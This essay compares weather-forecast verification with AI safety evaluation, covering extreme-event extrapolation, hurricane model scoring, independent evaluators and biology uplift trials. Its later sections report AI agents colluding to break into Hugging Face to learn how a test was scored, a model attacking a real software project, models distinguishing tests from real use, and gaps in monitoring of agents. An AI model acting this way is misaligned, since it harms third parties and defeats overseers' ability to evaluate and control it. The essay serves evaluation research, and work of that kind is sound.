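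For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, three rounds of the search reached prompts with a rarity of about 1 in 1,000. About a third of these prompts led to outputs of 20,000 or more tokens (word fragments), so the estimated chance of a random prompt producing such a long output is 3.4 in 10,000. The search took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such output.

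The first method requires access to the model's internals, while the second needs only its answers, so an outside tester can use it. Neither can estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use without a realistic sample of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from the vocabulary of a second model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of about 100. They say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating rates in deployment.

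The exact wording of a prompt can matter even more. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword one harmful question 25 times, the riskiest version raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about 1 in a million to 19%. They also used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to forecast the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every question in the 70% was another version of one in the 30%. The results therefore don't show whether the method works for new subjects.

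### Hiding the strongest storms from a weather model

Weather researchers have tested extrapolation more directly, by removing extremes from a model's training data and having it forecast them. Messori and colleagues describe an early example from 2019, in which a neural network learned to reproduce a simple chaotic system almost perfectly. When researchers left part of the system's behaviour out of the training data, the network did very badly on that part.

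Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another without the quarter that contained tropical cyclones of about Category 3 or above. For a control version, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong cyclones.

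They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and in these data Category 5 means below 970 hectopascals. The full and control versions forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. For the version trained without strong cyclones, forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When it started from a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

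This is better evidence of a cap than the growing errors on record-breaking weather in the April 2026 study, because the control version rules out a simple shortage of data as the cause. All three versions did about equally well on global weather and on weaker cyclones, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

The results were better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. A version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones had some skill on Category 5 storms there, and for 3 of 13 it did about as well as the full version. It had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because they form differently and have different wind patterns.

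### The Dubai rainfall

Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport recorded 144 millimetres of rain on 16 April 2024, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. In the ERA5 reanalysis, average rainfall over a 100-kilometre square around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value from 1979 to 2021 was 33 millimetres. GraphCast forecast 55 millimetres five days ahead and 41 millimetres eight days ahead.

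Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, argue that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere, a process they call translocation. Its training data contained many storms of the same type in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. This explanation fits the cyclone experiment, but they haven't shown it directly, which would require retraining GraphCast without those storms at great expense. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly accurately.

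Having similar cases in the training data doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In the same study, the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023 each brought 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast's forecasts five days ahead peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a similar storm that brought 126 millimetres. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to the smoothing of small-scale features, which affects common events too.

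Newer models may do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational AI models had a larger advantage near the cyclones than over the whole globe. But nobody removed strong cyclones from the models' training data, so the comparison doesn't test whether they can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The same is true of the tests on local records by Van Velthoven and colleagues.

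A model called StormGen has passed a test closer to the cyclone experiment. Its developers removed 96 of the longest and most intense rainstorms, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training data. They then gave it the early rainfall of each removed storm and told it to generate an extreme one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that StormGen produced storms well beyond the range of those it was trained on. Because StormGen was told to generate extreme storms, the test shows that an AI model can produce unseen extremes, but not that it can estimate how likely they are.

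### When to trust an extrapolation

In both fields, extrapolation has worked best when the rare cases arose in the same way as cases already in the data. Data on tropical cyclones in one ocean helped forecast those in another, but data on equally deep storms of a different type did not. Likewise, a line fitted to the scores of similar prompts can forecast the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set of the same kind, but not how the model will respond to a new kind of prompt.

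AI evaluators can check this by copying the cyclone experiment. For example, they could remove all the role-play prompts from a test, forecast the highest risk from the rest, and see whether the role-play prompts exceed the forecast. They could then repeat this for other kinds of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum did something similar in the password game. When they used only the mildest kind of prompt to forecast the results for the others, the squared error of the untrained model's forecasts rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

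Evaluators should also check how far they can extend the line before its forecasts become inaccurate. Before using 100,000 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 10 million, they could use 1,000 of them to forecast the riskiest of the full 100,000 and compare that forecast with the measured result. If a heavy tail and an exponential tail both fit the scores, evaluators should publish both forecasts, because the difference shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of tail.

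No such check can rule out a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of, but the zero-failure bound limits how common it can be. If a kind of prompt never appears in a random sample of 1,000, it could still make up as much as about 0.3% of real use, or 3,000 of every million prompts.

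## Real-time verification and who carries it out

The answers to a test can't leak if nobody knows them yet. Weather services have this protection every day because they issue and archive their forecasts before the weather arrives. Scoring those forecasts also tests how the forecasting system handles problems that hindcasts tend to leave out, such as late data and computer failures.

### How the National Hurricane Center scores itself

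The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) covers the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Every six hours it forecasts, up to five days ahead, the position and maximum wind of each tropical cyclone (the general name for hurricanes, typhoons and tropical storms). It later publishes a report on each storm and a verification report on the whole season. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) describes this routine.

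*Forecast Verification Report*, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), gives the rules the National Hurricane Center (NHC) used to score forecasts for the 2025 season. NHC scores each forecast as first issued, even if forecasters put out a special update an hour later. It compares the forecast with the "best track", a record of the storm's positions and winds that analysts finalize after the storm ends. It compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so that a model can't score better because it lacks forecasts for difficult storms. NHC also scores only the model output that forecasters could have used at the time. The noon run of the main US global model finishes about an hour after NHC publishes its noon forecast, so NHC scores an earlier run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength.

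The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses climatology and persistence but no information about the current atmosphere. Its error shows how difficult a season was to forecast. In 2025, NHC's two-day forecasts of Atlantic winds had an average error of 13.7 knots, 37% higher than over the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 40%, so NHC's skill went up slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. AI evaluators could measure difficulty the same way, by running one old, unchanged model on every new version of a test.

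The baseline is a better guide to forecast difficulty at short range than at long range. Between 1990 and 2009, its errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in NHC's one-day track errors, but only 23% of the variation in its five-day errors. Some critics would prefer an average of several good models as the baseline.

NHC also reports that it missed both of its goals for two-day Atlantic forecasts, which were set under a US law on government performance. Its position error was 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52, and its wind error was 13.7 knots against a goal of 10. NHC attributes the missed wind goal to the large share of storms that strengthened rapidly, and the baseline's larger errors support that explanation.

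NHC scores a forecast only if the storm was still a tropical cyclone at the time the forecast was for. If forecasters predict a hurricane for Friday and the storm dissipates on Thursday, NHC does not score the Friday forecast, so the average errors leave out this kind of false alarm.

NHC separately checks its forecasts of whether a storm will form. It made 664 of these for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, but in the seven-day outlook, storms formed more often than predicted when NHC gave them a 10–30% chance.

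### Testing AI models before and during use

ECMWF publishes scores for its own forecasts alongside those of other weather centres. Since August 2025 it has also run AI Weather Quest, a real-time competition in subseasonal forecasting. Each week, teams submit forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall for the third and fourth weeks ahead. For each place, they give the probability that the week's value will fall in each fifth of the historical range. A forecast of 20% for every fifth, which requires no knowledge of the coming weather, gets a skill score of zero.

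A weather service deciding whether to adopt a model can't wait years for a live record. The October 2025 workshop that WMO describes covered what to check before adoption. Besides the shared dataset, the specialists planned tests of physical consistency, tropical cyclone forecasts, and performance in regions that global studies often neglect, such as Africa and South Asia. They also called for tools that detect unrealistic forecasts, because training on some scores can lead a model to predict too much rain. The organisers want the project to support future WMO verification standards.

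NHC followed a similar order with Google DeepMind's cyclone model, which predicts the track and strength of storms. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says NHC and its partners verified and tested AI tools before using them for operational decisions. According to Google DeepMind (2025), researchers at Colorado State University had already found that its model had "comparable or greater skill than the best operational models" and looked forward to confirming this with real-time forecasts in the 2025 season.

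### How Google's model did

The table shows average errors in 2025 for the baseline, NHC's official forecast, and the average of Google's ensemble, all on the same cases. Track errors are in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

| | Baseline | NHC | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 2 days | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 2 days | 149.0 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
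| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 403.7 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind, 2 days | 22.9 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Atlantic wind, 5 days | 37.3 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 2 days | 16.8 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 5 days | 24.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

NHC reported that Google's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead. "Slightly" is modest, since Google's errors were 15–18% smaller at one to three days. The two were about equally accurate on wind in the Atlantic, and NHC was more accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

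The live record also supports a claim that Google made from hindcasts. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, based on storms from 2023 and 2024. In the Atlantic in 2025, Google's three-day track error was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the two-day error of 65.2 for ECMWF's physics-based model. The claim holds less well against combinations of models, the best of which had a two-day error of 52.5.

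NHC's forecasters could see Google's forecasts before issuing their own, so the table doesn't show how well NHC would have done without them. The forecasters also had a reason not to follow Google's model too closely. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, explains that NHC changes its forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy, because people planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't jump every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts shifted far more than NHC's. In Murphy's terms, NHC may be giving up some quality to make its forecasts more valuable to users.

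Lowry also reports preliminary figures for 2026, up to 6 September. Google's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than NHC's for forecasts five days ahead, and their wind errors were again about equal. The best wind forecasts came from a method that combines several models and corrects their biases.

Other AI models have done less well on wind. ECMWF's model did well on storm tracks in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in hindcasts of the 2025 storms. The correction doesn't yet cover the ensemble.

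### Hurricane Isaias

Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, in early October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports a preliminary analysis by the weather company HurriLab. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the United States put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, and their track errors were more than twice the five-year average. Google's ensembles were the most accurate, and three days ahead they predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service were the next most accurate.

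HurriLab scored each ensemble on how close it was to the actual track and whether its spread was suitable, adjusting the score so that larger ensembles had no unfair advantage. This comparison is fair, but it covers only one storm. Isaias also attracted attention because the models had disagreed and one group of them was badly wrong. The season-long figures are better evidence that Google's model is good.

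### Who did the measuring

Much of this evidence comes from people who have worked with Google. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who are listed first and second on NHC's verification report, helped write the *Nature* paper that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. So did James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures, and Hogsett, who has since left NHC and founded HurriLab.

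I don't think this makes the figures wrong. NHC's baseline, best tracks and same-case rule existed before Google's model did, and the model lost several of the comparisons in NHC's report. NHC's forecasts and best tracks are also public, so a sceptic can recalculate the errors.

A University at Albany team separately tested Google's model on 385 tropical cyclones around the world from June 2022 to May 2026. The study began as a graduate class project under Brian Tang and was published in *Geophysical Research Letters*. According to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, Google's model outperformed the US government's hurricane models overall from one to five days ahead. Beyond one day, it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. It was also at least as reliable as existing tools at predicting rapid strengthening, with fewer false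 alarms.

The study also found that the model tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, performed better in some oceans than in others, and gave probability ranges that were too narrow. Google only launched the model publicly in June 2025, so most of the four years of forecasts must have been hindcasts. Google's own tests used storms from 2023 and 2024, so the 2022 storms may have been in the training data, which is worth checking.

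The narrow ranges matter most for the worst storms. Suppose an ensemble predicts peak winds of 100 knots with a standard deviation of 10, when the right standard deviation is 15. It gives winds above 130 knots a 0.13% chance, but the true chance is 2.3%, about 17 times higher. Google enlarged its ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 in 2026 to capture rare scenarios. If a 1,000-member ensemble had the error in this example, about one member would exceed 130 knots when about 23 should. Adding members measures the tail of the model's distribution more precisely but doesn't correct errors in that distribution.

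Google's own researchers have reported the same problem. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), their paper on the next version, finds that errors are somewhat smaller than before but the predicted ranges for storm strength and size are generally even narrower. The researchers suggest the larger model may have overfitted the cyclone data.

### Errors in the record

A best track is an estimate too. NHC's analysts smooth out short wobbles in a storm's path, so the best track can be 5 to 10 miles from a position that forecasters knew precisely at the time. NHC also revises wind speeds after the event. When Hurricane Michael hit Florida in October 2018, NHC estimated its winds at 155 miles per hour. It raised the estimate to 160 the following April, which made Michael a Category 5 hurricane.

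Reanalyses are a worse guide to storm strength. In the tests of AI ensembles in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, the average maximum wind that ERA5 gave for the cyclones was only 16.6 metres per second, slightly below the threshold for a tropical storm. A model that agreed perfectly with ERA5 would therefore be a poor guide to how much damage a storm might do. (The earlier comparisons of record-breaking heat had a milder version of this problem, since the two reconstructions disagreed about which records fell.)

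Tornado records have a different weakness because they depend mostly on someone seeing the funnel or finding the damage. A tornado that crosses empty prairie at night may go unrecorded. If forecasters warned of it, their correct warning counts as a false alarm, and if they didn't, the miss isn't counted. The usual strength rating is also based on damage, so a violent tornado that hits nothing will probably get a low rating.

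AI companies likewise know only about incidents in the places they monitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Misbehaviour in those runs could easily have gone unrecorded. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

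Better monitoring will make the record look worse at first. If a company goes from monitoring 40% of its sessions to 80%, it will record about twice as many incidents even if its models behave as before. It should therefore publish the number of sessions it monitored alongside the number of incidents.

Automated graders add their own errors, which can be hard to notice. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, the same graders judged both the simulated and the real replies. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools, it will halve both the forecast rate and the recorded rate, so the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are wrong.

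### Who checks AI developers

A graduate class could check Google's hurricane forecasts because the forecasts and the storms were both public. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, so outside evaluators depend on what the developers let them see.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, by Jurkovic and colleagues, illustrates what evaluators can and can't do with such access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was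 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is more useful than simple agreement. If the risk is low because the models can't do much, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve. Someone who read only the public report would also have overrated the monitoring.

Both companies have since given evaluators closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can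 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Even without a veto, a developer can redact most of what a reader needs. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, and METR did tell readers how much was missing, but outsiders can't recalculate the estimate as they could with NHC's track errors, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

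Delays also matter more for AI than for hurricanes. NHC's verification report for 2025 came out in March 2026, before the next hurricane season. AI companies often release new models within months, so a delayed finding may be about a model most users have already stopped using.

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the controls must achieve. NHC's scoring rules, by contrast, were in place before Google's model arrived. The companies will also hire the auditors who judge them, and the commitments are voluntary.

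I think the rules for verification matter more than who pays the auditor. NHC scores its own forecasts, but it can't easily inflate its scores, because it can't change an archived forecast or leave out a storm it forecast badly. An independent auditor who sees only the cases a company selects has much less evidence. An auditor could start by asking for the complete archive of safety claims, which a calibration audit needs.

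### Investigations after an incident

NHC also writes a report on each storm, because counting errors doesn't explain why they happened. Two investigations in 2026 similarly examined cases where AI agents attacked real systems during tests.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation would be scored, rather than stealing the answers.

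It's hard to say how many events this was. An incident database might list one break-in, while a tally of misbehaving agents would come to 700. Neither figure gives a good estimate of how often an agent would do this alone, because the agents influenced each other. Without METR's investigation, someone might have treated them as 700 independent cases.

The other investigation concerned a test by the UK AI Security Institute, also in July, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project. The institute reported no resulting harm. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute put the model back in the same scenario and changed one detail at a time. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, although it often said that attacking would be harmful when asked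 separately. This makes it less likely that the model had simply misunderstood who the target was.

The institute could rerun the AI system itself, whereas meteorologists can rerun a hurricane only in a model of the atmosphere. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also described the replays as tests more often, so they might behave worse in situations they classify as real.

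Like NHC, the institute was examining its own work, since it had run the test in which the incident happened. But NHC reports on every tropical cyclone in its area, including those that never reach land, while AI investigators have mostly studied tests that went badly wrong. Suppose they find that 60% of the agents in an attack had discussed how the test would be scored. Such discussion would be a useful warning sign if only 5% of agents in uneventful tests did it, but not if 60% did. To find out, investigators would need to examine a random sample of uneventful tests as closely as they examine the attacks.

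## Stating dangerous-capability evaluations as forecasts that can be scored

Auditors can't score the verdict that a model gives its users "no significant uplift", however much access they have, because "significant" could mean either large enough to matter or too large to be due to chance. In the second sense, a small trial will usually find nothing significant. If a model tripled beginners' success rate at a task from 20% to 60%, a trial with five people in each group would have only about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

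### Turning a verdict into a forecast

A forecast of a trial's result must specify the outcome, the participants and their tools, the time window, the probability, and who judges whether the outcome occurred. Here is how a developer could write one for a harmless task, growing a culture of baker's yeast without contaminating it.

| | Verdict | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "No significant uplift" | The success rate with the model is at least 10 percentage points higher than without it |
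| People | "Novices" | 200 adults who have never worked in a laboratory, split at random into two equal groups |
| Tools | Not stated | Both groups can search the web, and one can also use the version of the model released on 1 March |
| Window | Not stated | Eight four-hour sessions, ending by 30 June |
| Probability | Not stated | 15% |
| Who decides | The developer | An outside laboratory that doesn't know which group grew each culture |

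Suppose the developer registers this forecast before the trial and a critic registers 40% for the same outcome. Their penalties would be:

| Trial result | Developer, Brier | Critic, Brier | Developer, logarithmic | Critic, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% succeed without the model, 34% with it | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 30% succeed without the model, 45% with it | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.90 | 0.92 |

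A 4-point gap would favour the developer by a factor of only 1.4, and a 15-point gap would favour the critic by a factor of 2.7. Either result would be weak evidence of who has the better judgement, so they would need to forecast many trials.

Because the forecast is about a trial result, it has to allow for luck. If 30% of people succeed with or without the model, the group with the model will still finish at least 10 points ahead in about 7% of trials. If the model adds 10 points, the group will finish that far ahead in only slightly more than half of trials. So a forecaster who is certain that the model is useless should forecast 7%. Someone who sees a one-in-six chance that the model adds 10 points, and otherwise expects it to add nothing, should forecast 15%.

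The forecast also needs a rule for what happens if someone changes the test. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the survey, reports that OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April, so nobody could score the question.

### A ladder of outcomes

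The same template works for a catastrophe, but the score would not be meaningful for decades. AI evaluators could adapt the compromise that Haiden described for weather, scoring the events that are frequent enough to count and studying the most extreme ones case by case. They would need a graded set of outcomes, from common and mild to rare and severe.

| Outcome | Example of a question | How to check the forecasts |
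|---|---|---|
| Benchmark result | Will any model score above 60% on a named virology test by December? | Score them, with many results a year |
| Controlled human trial | Will beginners do at least 10 points better with the model? | Score them, with a few results a year |
| Minor incident | How many times in the next six months will an agent get out of its test environment without causing harm? | Score them, if companies monitor and report incidents consistently |
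| Severe harm | Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028? | Record the probabilities and study each case or near miss in detail |

A weather event that happens once or twice a year at one station happens thousands of times a year across a large network, while AI evaluators may get only a handful of good trials. The ladder is also useful only if results at one level help predict results at the next.

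### From benchmarks to people

The best evidence on this comes from biology. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, most of them with an image. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own expertise. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. Given these results, one might expect such a model to greatly help a beginner in a laboratory.

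*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone could search the web, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

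The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Summarizing that result as "no significant uplift" would be accurate but misleading. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The group with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, though these steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI makes success at a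 typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Beginners gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on hard biology problems, some with time limits as long as 13 hours. But the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Beginners therefore miss some of the benefit of a model's ability because they have to ask the right questions and recognise wrong answers, and they seem to miss more of it at the laboratory bench. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Models also often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and 40% of the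 participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model.

A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of uplift in a laboratory. A low score is better evidence of safety, since a model that knows less than the experts is unlikely to teach a beginner much, but current models no longer get low scores on most of these tests.

### From people to incidents and disasters

Trials can overstate or understate the danger, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger. They can overstate it because they remove obstacles. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Trials can also understate the danger. One of the researchers argues in a post for METR (2026) that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other people may spend months building tools that make a model more useful.

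A trial also measures only what people are able to do. Incidents also depend on how many people want to cause harm, whether the developer's safeguards stop them and whether anyone notices the attempt. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) quantifies these factors for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti considers a hypothetical trial which finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

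The 90% ranges are 0.02–1.4% before the rise and 0.15–13% after it. They overlap so much that even a clear trial result would leave a lot of doubt about the size of the risk. But a trial could show whether a model crosses Righetti's capability thresholds, so forecasters can be scored on predicting that long before anyone can score the epidemic estimate.

Minor incidents are a guide to severe ones only if both arise in the same way, which the snowmelt floods and the hurricane did not. A company might see dozens of agents break out of test environments by exploiting configuration mistakes and still learn little about an agent that hides its abilities. Evaluators face the same problem when they watch for an easier "precursor" capability as an early warning of a dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways this can fail. The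 dangerous capability may appear before the next scheduled test, or without the expected precursor.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should state such assumptions openly, including that the precursor is necessary and that it appears early enough before the dangerous capability for evaluators to catch it in time. Evaluators could also state some of these assumptions as forecasts. For example, an evaluator could register an 80% chance that the first model to pass the harder test will come out at least six months after the first to pass the easier one. Over several pairs of tests, the evaluator would learn how often the easier test gives early warning.

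### How well people have forecast AI capabilities

Several groups of forecasters have already had their predictions checked at the lower levels of the ladder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 people predicted the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The 2025 survey that Epoch AI helped analyse had 421 forecasters, many of them early in AI careers.

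| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | When will AI match the best virology team? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| 77 | What share of novices will complete the three core tasks without AI? | 12% | 6.6% |
| 77 | What share will complete them with AI? | 27% | 5.2% |
| 421 | What will be the best score in 2025 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills? | 62% | 82% |
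| 421 | Will OpenAI raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to high in 2025? | 30% | Yes |
| 421 | Will it raise its cybersecurity risk level to medium? | 60% | Yes |
| 421 | Will it raise its risk level for model autonomy to medium? | 65% | Yes |

The virology forecast was wrong by more than five years, and o3 matched the best team within months of the survey. The forecasters were partly wrong about what AI could already do. SecureBio found that a model released in February 2024 had beaten the median virologist, although matching the best team is harder.

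In the laboratory trial, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much from AI. If the true success rate with AI had been the forecast 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been only about one in a million. The 12% forecast without AI was much more reasonable, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The researchers had been even more optimistic, planning the trial's size around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

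The 77 forecasters included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because their knowledge made the tasks look easier than they are for a beginner. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply it would make success twice as likely. The trial was too small to show which of these two groups estimated AI's effect more accurately.

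In these two studies, models mastered a test sooner than experts predicted, but experts overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. These results make it hard to accept a general rule that experts underestimate AI. A forecaster who was right about the benchmark could easily have been more wrong about the trial.

The risk-level forecasts were poor too. The three median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, though three related questions are a tiny sample. The questions were also about what OpenAI would declare, which can differ from what its models could do, since OpenAI adopted the high biological rating as a precaution. Disclosure also affected the forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI reports that many of the forecasters who gave reasons expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it.

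Statistical methods have made mistakes of similar size. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated from models' release dates to predict that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by the start of 2026, and warned that this might be too conservative. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 80.9%, and the median human forecast was 88%.

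Simple baselines can also be hard to beat. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But the superforecasters were far too cautious about AI. They gave only a 2.3% chance that it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

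The same study found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term catastrophic risks. A good record of forecasting benchmark results is therefore not yet a reason to trust someone's estimate of the probability of severe harm.

### Checking forecasts that depend on a condition

Some forecasts connect one level of the ladder to another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team. AI then reached that level, but when Parry and colleagues later asked their 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median forecast was again 0.3%.

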